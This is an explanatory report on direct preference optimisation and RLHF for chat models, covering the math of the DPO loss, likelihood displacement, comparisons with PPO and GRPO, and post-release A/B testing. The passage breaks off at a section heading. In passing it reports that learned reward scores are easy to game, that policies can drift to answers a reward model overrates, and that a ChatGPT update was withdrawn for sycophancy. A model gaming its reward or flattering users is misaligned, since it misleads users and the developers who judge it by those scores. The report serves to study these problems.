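# Direct preference optimisation for deployed chat models: training, user feedback and A/B testing

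## How is a chat model trained on preferences and tested on users?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and one the judge rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The judges may be paid annotators, other language models or the product's users. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train the forerunners of ChatGPT. Developers of chat models now use both methods, sometimes on the same model. Before releasing a new version to everyone, the developer usually tests it on a small share of users.

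### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes an answer by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which researchers who train models on preferences call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

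Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and it acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with 32 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining took about 47 days, and the later stages, called post-training, took about nine, including repeat runs to find good settings. Post-training is necessary because a pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

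Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to answer users. The developer collects example conversations and trains the model to imitate the replies. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, explains that developers usually leave the user's tokens out of it so that the model learns to write replies rather than user messages. SFT datasets have become much larger. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, used nine million examples at Amazon.

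Preference training shows a model which of two passable replies a judge likes better, which it can't learn from imitating a single good reply. People also tend to find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. This training mostly changes the manner of an answer: how direct it is, how long it is and how well it suits the request. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report that this stage raised the chat scores of a Swiss open model by 8.7 points at the smaller of two sizes and by 25.9 at the larger.

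In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scorer is a program that checks a sum or runs a test suite, developers call its scores verifiable rewards. If the scorer is a model trained on preferences, the reinforcement learning is a form of preference training, known as RLHF. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it reshapes attempts that the model already makes and cannot reward one that never occurs.

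Developers run preference training at different points. Ettinger and colleagues ran DPO before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while Xu and colleagues ran it after. Chang and colleagues made RLHF the last of eight stages to limit how long the model trained on a learned preference score, which is easy to game.

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view, the later stages of training add little knowledge and mainly teach the model format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight models before and after post-training. Simple classifiers could tell from the models' internal states whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' own answers did not reflect that information, and post-training made the answers worse on average. On true and false statements containing negations, post-training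 instead corrected answers that several of the base models got wrong. In both cases the information was already in the model, and training mostly changed how well the answers reflected it.

A result from Xu and colleagues also supports the hypothesis. Their smaller model gained 13 points on knowledge tests during a preference stage that trained it only on its own sampled answers, which are unlikely to have taught it many new facts. SFT fits the hypothesis less well. Chang and colleagues regard it as a stage that builds capability, which is easy to believe given its 27 billion tokens of example replies, many of them reasoning or agent transcripts from other models.

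### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. In Lambert's example, the prompt is a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer is that the colour comes from Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer is that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

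The pair records which answer won, but not by how much or why. To learn from many such records a developer needs an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

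P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer 1 has a reward of 3 and answer 2 has a reward of 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), which is about 0.73, so the judge picks answer 1 about 73% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 102 would give the same 73% because the gap is still 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

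A gap of 1 still leaves plenty of disagreement. Two judges who look at such a pair independently will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would correspond to a gap of roughly 1.6 if all pairs were alike. (That this figure matches the 73% above is a coincidence.)

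The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score for everybody, which is awkward for a product with millions of users. If half the users like long answers and half like short ones, the fitted gap between a long and a short answer is near zero, as if nobody cared about length. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems right.

### RLHF in three steps

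The first step is to collect pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so it is much quicker than comparing two answers at a time.

The second step is to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of token probabilities. For each pair, training lowers the loss

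−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. The result is a useful but fallible judge. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time, against 72% for the labellers in the training data. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves. It also means that nearly three comparisons in ten come out wrong, in a score that the next step tries to push as high as it can.

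In the third step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. The classic choice of algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A penalty holds the policy near a frozen copy of the model from which this training started, usually the SFT model, which goes by the name of reference model. The full objective is:

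maximise over π: E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over prompts x and over answers y that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers. It measures how much likelier the policy makes its answers than the reference model would. Beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. With β at 0.1, an answer ten times likelier under the policy than under the reference model loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 of a reward point. With β at 1 it loses 2.3 points, and few answers have a high enough reward to offset that.

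Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, so a policy that moves far from them can produce text that the reward model badly overrates. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes DPO as combining the second and third steps into one loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training.

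### On-policy and off-policy data

In RLHF, the policy trains on answers it has just generated, which are called on-policy data. Answers from any other source, such as an older version of the model, a different model or a human writer, are off-policy. The original form of DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. Even if the reference model generated every answer, the data become off-policy as soon as the first update changes the policy.

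DPO's training signal comes from text that the current model did not write. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists this among the suspected reasons why DPO could have a lower performance ceiling than reinforcement learning. A model learns little about the mistakes it does make from a pair of answers it would never produce.

Online DPO builds new preference pairs from the model's own answers during training, instead of relying only on stored pairs. When Xu and colleagues trained their smaller model this way, it wrote 12 answers to each prompt, a second language model scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The DPO loss updated the model on a batch of these pairs, and the updated model wrote the answers for the next batch. They trained their larger model with DPO on stored pairs first and then online, with only eight answers per prompt because generation at that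 size takes a lot of compute.

### After release

In production, developers rarely carry out the three steps of RLHF only once, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The developer logs conversations and users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down, a request for a new answer, or whether they continue the conversation. Annotators and models turn some of this material into training data. The developer then trains a candidate model and scores it on stored prompts (offline evaluation). If the scores look good, the developer runs an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the candidate while another group keeps the current model. The developer then ships or rejects the candidate, and the logging starts again.

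*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of a model that Meta built in this way for user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Each of the later eight went through a seven-day A/B test, and by Meta's own measurements seven of them raised engagement, meaning roughly how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. Higher engagement does not establish that the answers got better for the people reading them.

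OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety tests, and then a small A/B test that tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. OpenAI published this description after withdrawing an update that had done well in both the offline evaluations and the A/B test.

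Logged conversations are on-policy for the model version that produced them, but become less so as newer versions replace it. Nie and colleagues therefore rebuilt part of their training set from recent traffic with each model update.

The word "online" has two meanings in this literature. In "online DPO" and "online reinforcement learning", the model trains on answers sampled during training, which need not involve live users. In "online evaluation", it means a test on live users. Nie and colleagues use the word in both senses. From here on, this report uses "online" only in the training sense and calls a test on live users an A/B test or a live test. "Offline" is less ambiguous because it refers to stored data in both contexts, whether pairs in offline DPO or prompts in offline evaluation.

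## How does DPO turn preference pairs into a loss?

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Researchers already had an exact formula for the best policy under that objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted it into the Bradley-Terry model. This produces a loss that a developer can compute from preference pairs alone.

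### The derivation

For a given reward r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. It then divides by the normaliser Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99.995% of the time when β is 0.1.

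Nobody can use this formula directly, because a real prompt has far too many possible answers to sum over. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This line also shows why π* is the best policy. Substituting the line into the RLHF objective for one prompt gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so every other policy scores lower.

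The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(β log(π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

(From here on the formulas leave out the prompt.) The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. That means minimising, on average over the pairs,

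loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward. Researchers call that quantity the implicit reward, and the margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this substitution.

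Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping Z(x) does not restrict the rewards DPO can represent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the best policy, and among rewards that differ only in this way, one has the form β log(π / π_ref).

The DPO loss takes little computation. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each pair needs four of these sums, one for each answer from both the policy and the reference model. Lambert points out that a developer can compute the reference model's sums once, before training, which halves peak memory.

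### What the gradient does, and what beta does

For one pair, with r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the last bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The sigmoid in the middle is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer's is higher by 2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

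The implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the start of training, not the probability itself. Every pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model gives the rejected answer a million times the probability of the chosen one.

Beta (β) sets how far the policy must move to match a given preference. If 73% of judges prefer the chosen answer, the matching margin is 1. With β at 1, the policy reaches that margin by raising the log-probability of the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, by 1. With β at 0.1 the increase has to be 10, and with β at 0.01 it has to be 100. A low β therefore allows large departures from the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

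Lambert writes that beta fixes the policy's distance from the reference model in DPO, because each step moves directly toward the optimum for that beta. This is right if the data define a finite optimum. With one label per pair they often don't, and then the learning rate and the number of passes over the data also affect how far the policy moves from the reference model.

### One pair, worked through

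Suppose β is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities of two answers as follows.

| | Reference model | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −40 | −42 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −50 | −60 | −10 | −1.0 |

The margin is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8. Before training it was 0, so the loss was −log σ(0), or 0.693. The loss is now −log σ(0.8), or about 0.371, so training has gone well by the measure that DPO minimises. The pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.31.

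Yet the chosen answer has become about seven times less likely than before, because its log-probability fell by 2. The rejected answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so the margin and the loss would have been the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen to −38 and the rejected answer's had fallen to −56.

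### Likelihood displacement

Probabilities must add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

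DPO can shift probability from the preferred response to one with the opposite meaning, even when it trains on a single preference pair. Razin and colleagues tested this with a prompt that gave models a statement and asked them to say in one word whether they agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

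A language model has a vector for each token, and the better that vector matches the model's internal state, the more likely the token is. When "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, subtracting their vectors cancels most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated word or even an opposite one.

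The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Sampling the pairs from the model being trained, which many developers recommend, did not prevent this drop.

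Razin and colleagues also devised a score to identify the pairs likely to cause displacement, based on how similar the two answers are in the model's internal representations. The score predicted displacement well, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar by this score raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

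A further cause is that the DPO loss only weakly constrains answers outside the data. The penalty in RLHF covers every answer the policy might give. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has stayed near the reference model on other answers. Under the narrower penalty, if some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best policy reduces the probability of the answers in the dataset, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its original value.

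*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering a rejected answer's probability may also move probability from nearly all the alternatives to whichever one the model already rated most likely.

### How much harm it does, and what helps

Displacement is common, but DPO has still improved many chat models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction-following. A question about holiday plans has thousands of good answers, so losing some probability on one of them matters little. But *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning. It suggests displacement as a reason, since such problems have only a few correct answers.

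Longer training seems to make things worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with β at 0.01, and tracked the probability of each chosen answer over four passes through the data. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The two declines happened together, but that does not prove that one caused the other.

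Their remedy, SquaredPO, amounts to DPO with a beta that grows as an answer's probability falls, so that the loss resists further falls. Its win rate stayed close to 51% throughout, which is much better than 34.7%. After a single pass, however, it was no better than DPO, and neither method had improved much on the original model. On this evidence, a developer who stops after one pass would gain little from SquaredPO.

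A more common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusals more. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds theoretical and experimental weaknesses in the SFT term and in DPOP, a variant that penalises falls in the chosen answer's probability. It proposes a loss that guarantees a lower bound on that probability.

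DPO can still harm a model when the chosen answers stay likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term and log-probabilities averaged per token. The chosen answers' likelihood barely changed, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. Accuracy held steady at extracting facts, fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls, and fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. Most of the training pairs favoured long analytical answers, while the sorting task required a bare label, which may explain the 30-point drop. Yuan did not train a model without the SFT term, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving it out would have done more harm.

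*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants on school maths problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and five runs of each method. DPOP scored 3.9 points higher than plain DPO. Cal-DPO, which is designed to keep the chosen answer's implicit reward from falling, scored 2.4 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Plain DPO's scores varied by more than two points from run to run, so five runs are too few to rule out a useful gain.

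Some reports also use the term "displacement" loosely. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose early in DPO training and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. A reward of +2 means the chosen answers were still more likely than before training. They had lost part of an earlier gain, which is a milder problem than the one Razin and colleagues defined. Lambert's verdict that the exact impact of displacement "is not well known" still looks fair for general chat, but the danger is well established for pairs of near-identical answers on safety questions.

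### Does the equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference model?

The derivation implies that DPO and RLHF aim at the same policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only if the reference model is good enough. Their argument uses a pair's log-ratio, which is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. It follows from the formula for the best policy that

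log-ratio under π* = log-ratio under π_ref + reward gap / β

Suppose the log-ratio of the chosen answer to the rejected one is −12 under the reference model, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1. The best policy then has a log-ratio of −12 + 10 = −2, which makes the rejected answer about seven times likelier than the chosen one. According to Yang and colleagues, RLHF and DPO are equivalent if and only if the best policy's log-ratio is positive for every pair. When it isn't, they say, RLHF settles at that log-ratio, here −2, while DPO keeps raising it.

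This does not hold for the kind of data that the derivation assumes. With a reward gap of 1, 73% of judges pick the chosen answer and 27% pick the other one. A large dataset would contain the pair with both labels, in those proportions. The average DPO loss is then

−0.73 log σ(margin) − 0.27 log σ(−margin)

which is lowest, at 0.582, when the margin is exactly 1. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that the log-ratio has risen by 10, from −12 to −2. That is RLHF's answer. Reversing the ranking would take a margin above 1.2, where the loss is already higher, at 0.586. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the final log-ratio is positive. If the data also cover all the answers the policy could give, and the policy is flexible enough to fit them, DPO and RLHF have the same minimiser however bad the reference model is.

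Yang and colleagues concede much of this in the paper's appendix, where they write that the substitution in the derivation is valid whatever the sign, and that RLHF's best policy also favours the rejected answer in such cases. The problem is in their proof of the "only if" part. To show that DPO has a different optimum, they make the chosen answer slightly more likely than it is under RLHF's best policy and observe that the DPO loss falls. It does fall if every label favours the chosen answer, but then it would also fall for a pair that the reference model ranks correctly. The "if" part of the proof uses Bradley-Terry probabilities, under which some labels favour the rejected answer. The two parts therefore differ because they assume different data, not because of the quality of the reference model.

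The remaining observation, that the shared optimum can rank a pair wrongly, is correct and useful, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already derived it for both methods in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Their formula multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of judges who prefer the chosen answer. In the example, the ranking would be correct if slightly more than 77% of judges, rather than 73%, preferred the chosen answer, or if the developer lowered β to 0.05.

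Yang and colleagues report that the optimum ranks 45.5% of pairs in the wrong order for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. In their data, though, the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47. With so small a correction from the rewards, the 45.5% is little more than a count of the pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. An average of 0.20 also implies an average reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that judges were split 50.5 to 49.5. It seems more likely that the reward scores were on some other scale.

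Chen and colleagues used the actual shares of human raters who preferred each response in another dataset and got a very different result. For four open chat models, the optimum ranked between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly at the median of the beta values they tried. These figures are probably too high, because a unanimous vote counts as an infinite reward gap however few people voted. The models themselves ranked only 40% to 42% of the pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length, so most of their misrankings came from falling short of the optimum.

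A model can misrank pairs by this measure and still be a good chatbot. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain many tokens, and a model may never produce either answer in a stored pair. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

Yang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about how DPO performs in practice than about whether it is equivalent to RLHF. They spoiled a reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judges answers to everyday requests, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%. Their own method, CPO, which requires a larger margin for pairs with improbable answers, reached 24% to 28%. A bad starting point evidently hurts DPO, and an extra margin helps. But CPO is designed to have a different optimum from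 RLHF, and the experiment had no RLHF arm starting from the same spoiled model. With the same beta, RLHF's optimum would have had the same bad ratios.

### One label per pair

Real preference data rarely look like the data in the derivation. According to Chen and colleagues, the great majority of datasets either have one rater per pair or publish only the majority choice. The pair then appears once, with one label, and its loss is simply −log σ(margin). This has no minimum. It gets closer to zero as the margin grows, so a sufficiently flexible policy could go on lowering it forever, whatever the value of beta and however good the reference model. (Variants of the loss that assume some labels are wrong bring back a finite minimum.)

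RLHF's reward model trains on the same one-sided labels with the same form of loss, so its scores could also drift apart. But the developer then freezes the reward model and trains the policy on its fixed rewards with a KL penalty, an objective that has a finite optimum. DPO has no separate stage at which the rewards stop changing, so the two methods differ on finite data.

In practice DPO training also stops long before the margin becomes infinite, and for badly ranked pairs it may stop too soon. A pair with a reference log-ratio of −47, one standard deviation below zero in Yang and colleagues' data, needs a margin of 4.7 before the chosen answer becomes the more likely one. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.009, so it still pushes the model in the right direction, but only very weakly. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reversed the order of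 a pair that the reference model had wrong, and that fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers beforehand did little to improve that model's rankings.

The other assumption that fails is that the preference data covers the answers the model might give. A typical dataset has two answers per prompt, and the loss constrains only the ratio of their probabilities. If a third answer becomes likelier during DPO, no term in the loss for that prompt reflects the change. In RLHF, a third answer that becomes common will appear in the policy's samples, receive a score and incur the KL penalty. This protects against displacement, provided the reward model gives a bad third answer a low score.

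## Does DPO match RLHF in controlled comparisons?

DPO usually does not match RLHF when it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In most experiments that use the same starting model and similar data, PPO and other methods that train on freshly sampled answers do better, by margins that range from less than a point to very large. Most of the gap disappears when DPO also trains on fresh answers. There are exceptions in both directions, and nearly all the evidence comes from models with 34 billion parameters or fewer, scored by programs or other models rather than by users.

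### Early comparisons with PPO

The paper that introduced DPO reported that, on a task of writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. But PPO is hard to run well, and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much its results depend on its settings. With small batches, PPO reduced the share of introductory programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter code model could solve in five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, rescaled rewards and a reference model that slowly follows the policy raised the share to 44.4%.

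They then compared their tuned PPO with DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a scorer labels them, DPO trains the model on the labelled answers, and the cycle repeats.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to risky requests | 41.6% | 55.4% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Programming, introductory | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
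| Programming, competition level | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Much of DPO's poor safety performance came from a mismatch between the model and the data. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers first raised DPO's safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8%. Iterative DPO, which started from that fine-tuned model, was about as safe as PPO, but its answers were less helpful. The difference was smaller in ordinary conversation, where GPT-4 chose PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied.

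The 0% on CodeContests is hard to interpret. The model was trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none of which it had written, and after one pass it produced meaningless fragments of code. That looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues also studied PPO's settings in detail but not DPO's, so their comparison partly reflects how carefully each method was tuned. DPO's settings matter too. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained a Microsoft model under a wide range of settings, and many of the DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model.

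Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. When they trained the same open model on the same preference data, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across a range of benchmarks, and by up to 2.5 points in maths. Better preference data mattered most, adding up to 8 points in instruction-following and truthfulness. The choice of algorithm came next, then the quality of the reward model, then the use of extra prompts. A better reward model added up to 5 points in maths but very little elsewhere, so it ranks below the choice of algorithm. On these figures, a developer with a weak dataset should improve the data before replacing DPO with PPO.

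### The three-answer counterexample

Xu, Fu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to distrust DPO. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which A is preferred to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's best policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss for this pair is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero, its minimum, when b is zero, for any positive a. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 and gives 0.9 to C, an answer that doesn't appear in the preference data, therefore has the same loss as one that always answers A. PPO can't give C any probability, because its best policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities, and C's is zero.

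The example shows an outcome that the loss permits, but training may not produce it. If every answer had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's alone, and C would never end up with the highest score. C's score can rise only when answers share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested this on a small network, using eight prompts and eight possible answers. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such answers low.

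PPO's protection is also weaker in practice than in the table, because a real language model gives no answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose C starts with a probability of 0.1% and β is 0.1. If the reward model scores C the same as A, PPO's best policy gives C a probability of about 0.2%. If the reward model overrates C by one point relative to A, that probability rises to 98%.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO against GRPO

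PPO and offline DPO differ both in their loss and in where their training answers come from, so either difference could explain a gap between them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a study from Meta, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt. It then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Unlike PPO, GRPO does not need a second network to predict the score of an unfinished answer.

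The DPO runs differed in how often the copy of the model that writes the answers received the latest weights. It received them after every training step in fully online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO. All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline run also trained on answers from that model, so its data came from an earlier version of the model being trained rather than from a different model.

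One task was maths, where a program checked the final answer. Each DPO pair contained a random correct answer and a random wrong one, and training skipped any problem on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong. The other task was chat, using 1,000 opening messages that users had sent to ChatGPT. Chat has no answer key, so an open reward model called Athene scored the replies. DPO paired the best reply with the worst, while GRPO used the scores directly.

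| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length.)

With the same loss and scorer, DPO trained on fresh answers scored 5 points higher than offline DPO in maths and about 22 points higher on AlpacaEval. A copy of the model wrote these answers. In maths, updating that copy every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9, as good as updating it every step. In chat, 100 steps amounted to about three passes through the prompts, and training became unstable.

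Neither online DPO nor GRPO is clearly better. Their difference in maths is well within the published error, and the true uncertainty is larger because that error comes from sampling 50 answers to each problem, not from repeating the training. In chat, online DPO leads on AlpacaEval and GRPO leads on Arena-Hard, but when an older version of GPT-4 judged Arena-Hard, online DPO led there too, by 62.8 to 59.1.

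The training data mattered more than the choice between the two online methods. Online DPO on chat alone cut the maths score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together scored 57.3 in maths, close to the best maths score, and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, better than training on chat alone. Training on maths first and then chat erased the maths gain, while the reverse order kept most of it.

With online DPO, maths answers could become very short if the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Chat answers grew longer because Athene tends to score longer answers higher, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when they chose which version of the model to keep. Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem, since the chosen answers' log-probabilities did not fall much and adding an SFT term did not help. DPO needs less memory per training step than GRPO because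 it learns from two answers per prompt rather than the whole group.

### Why does offline training fall behind?

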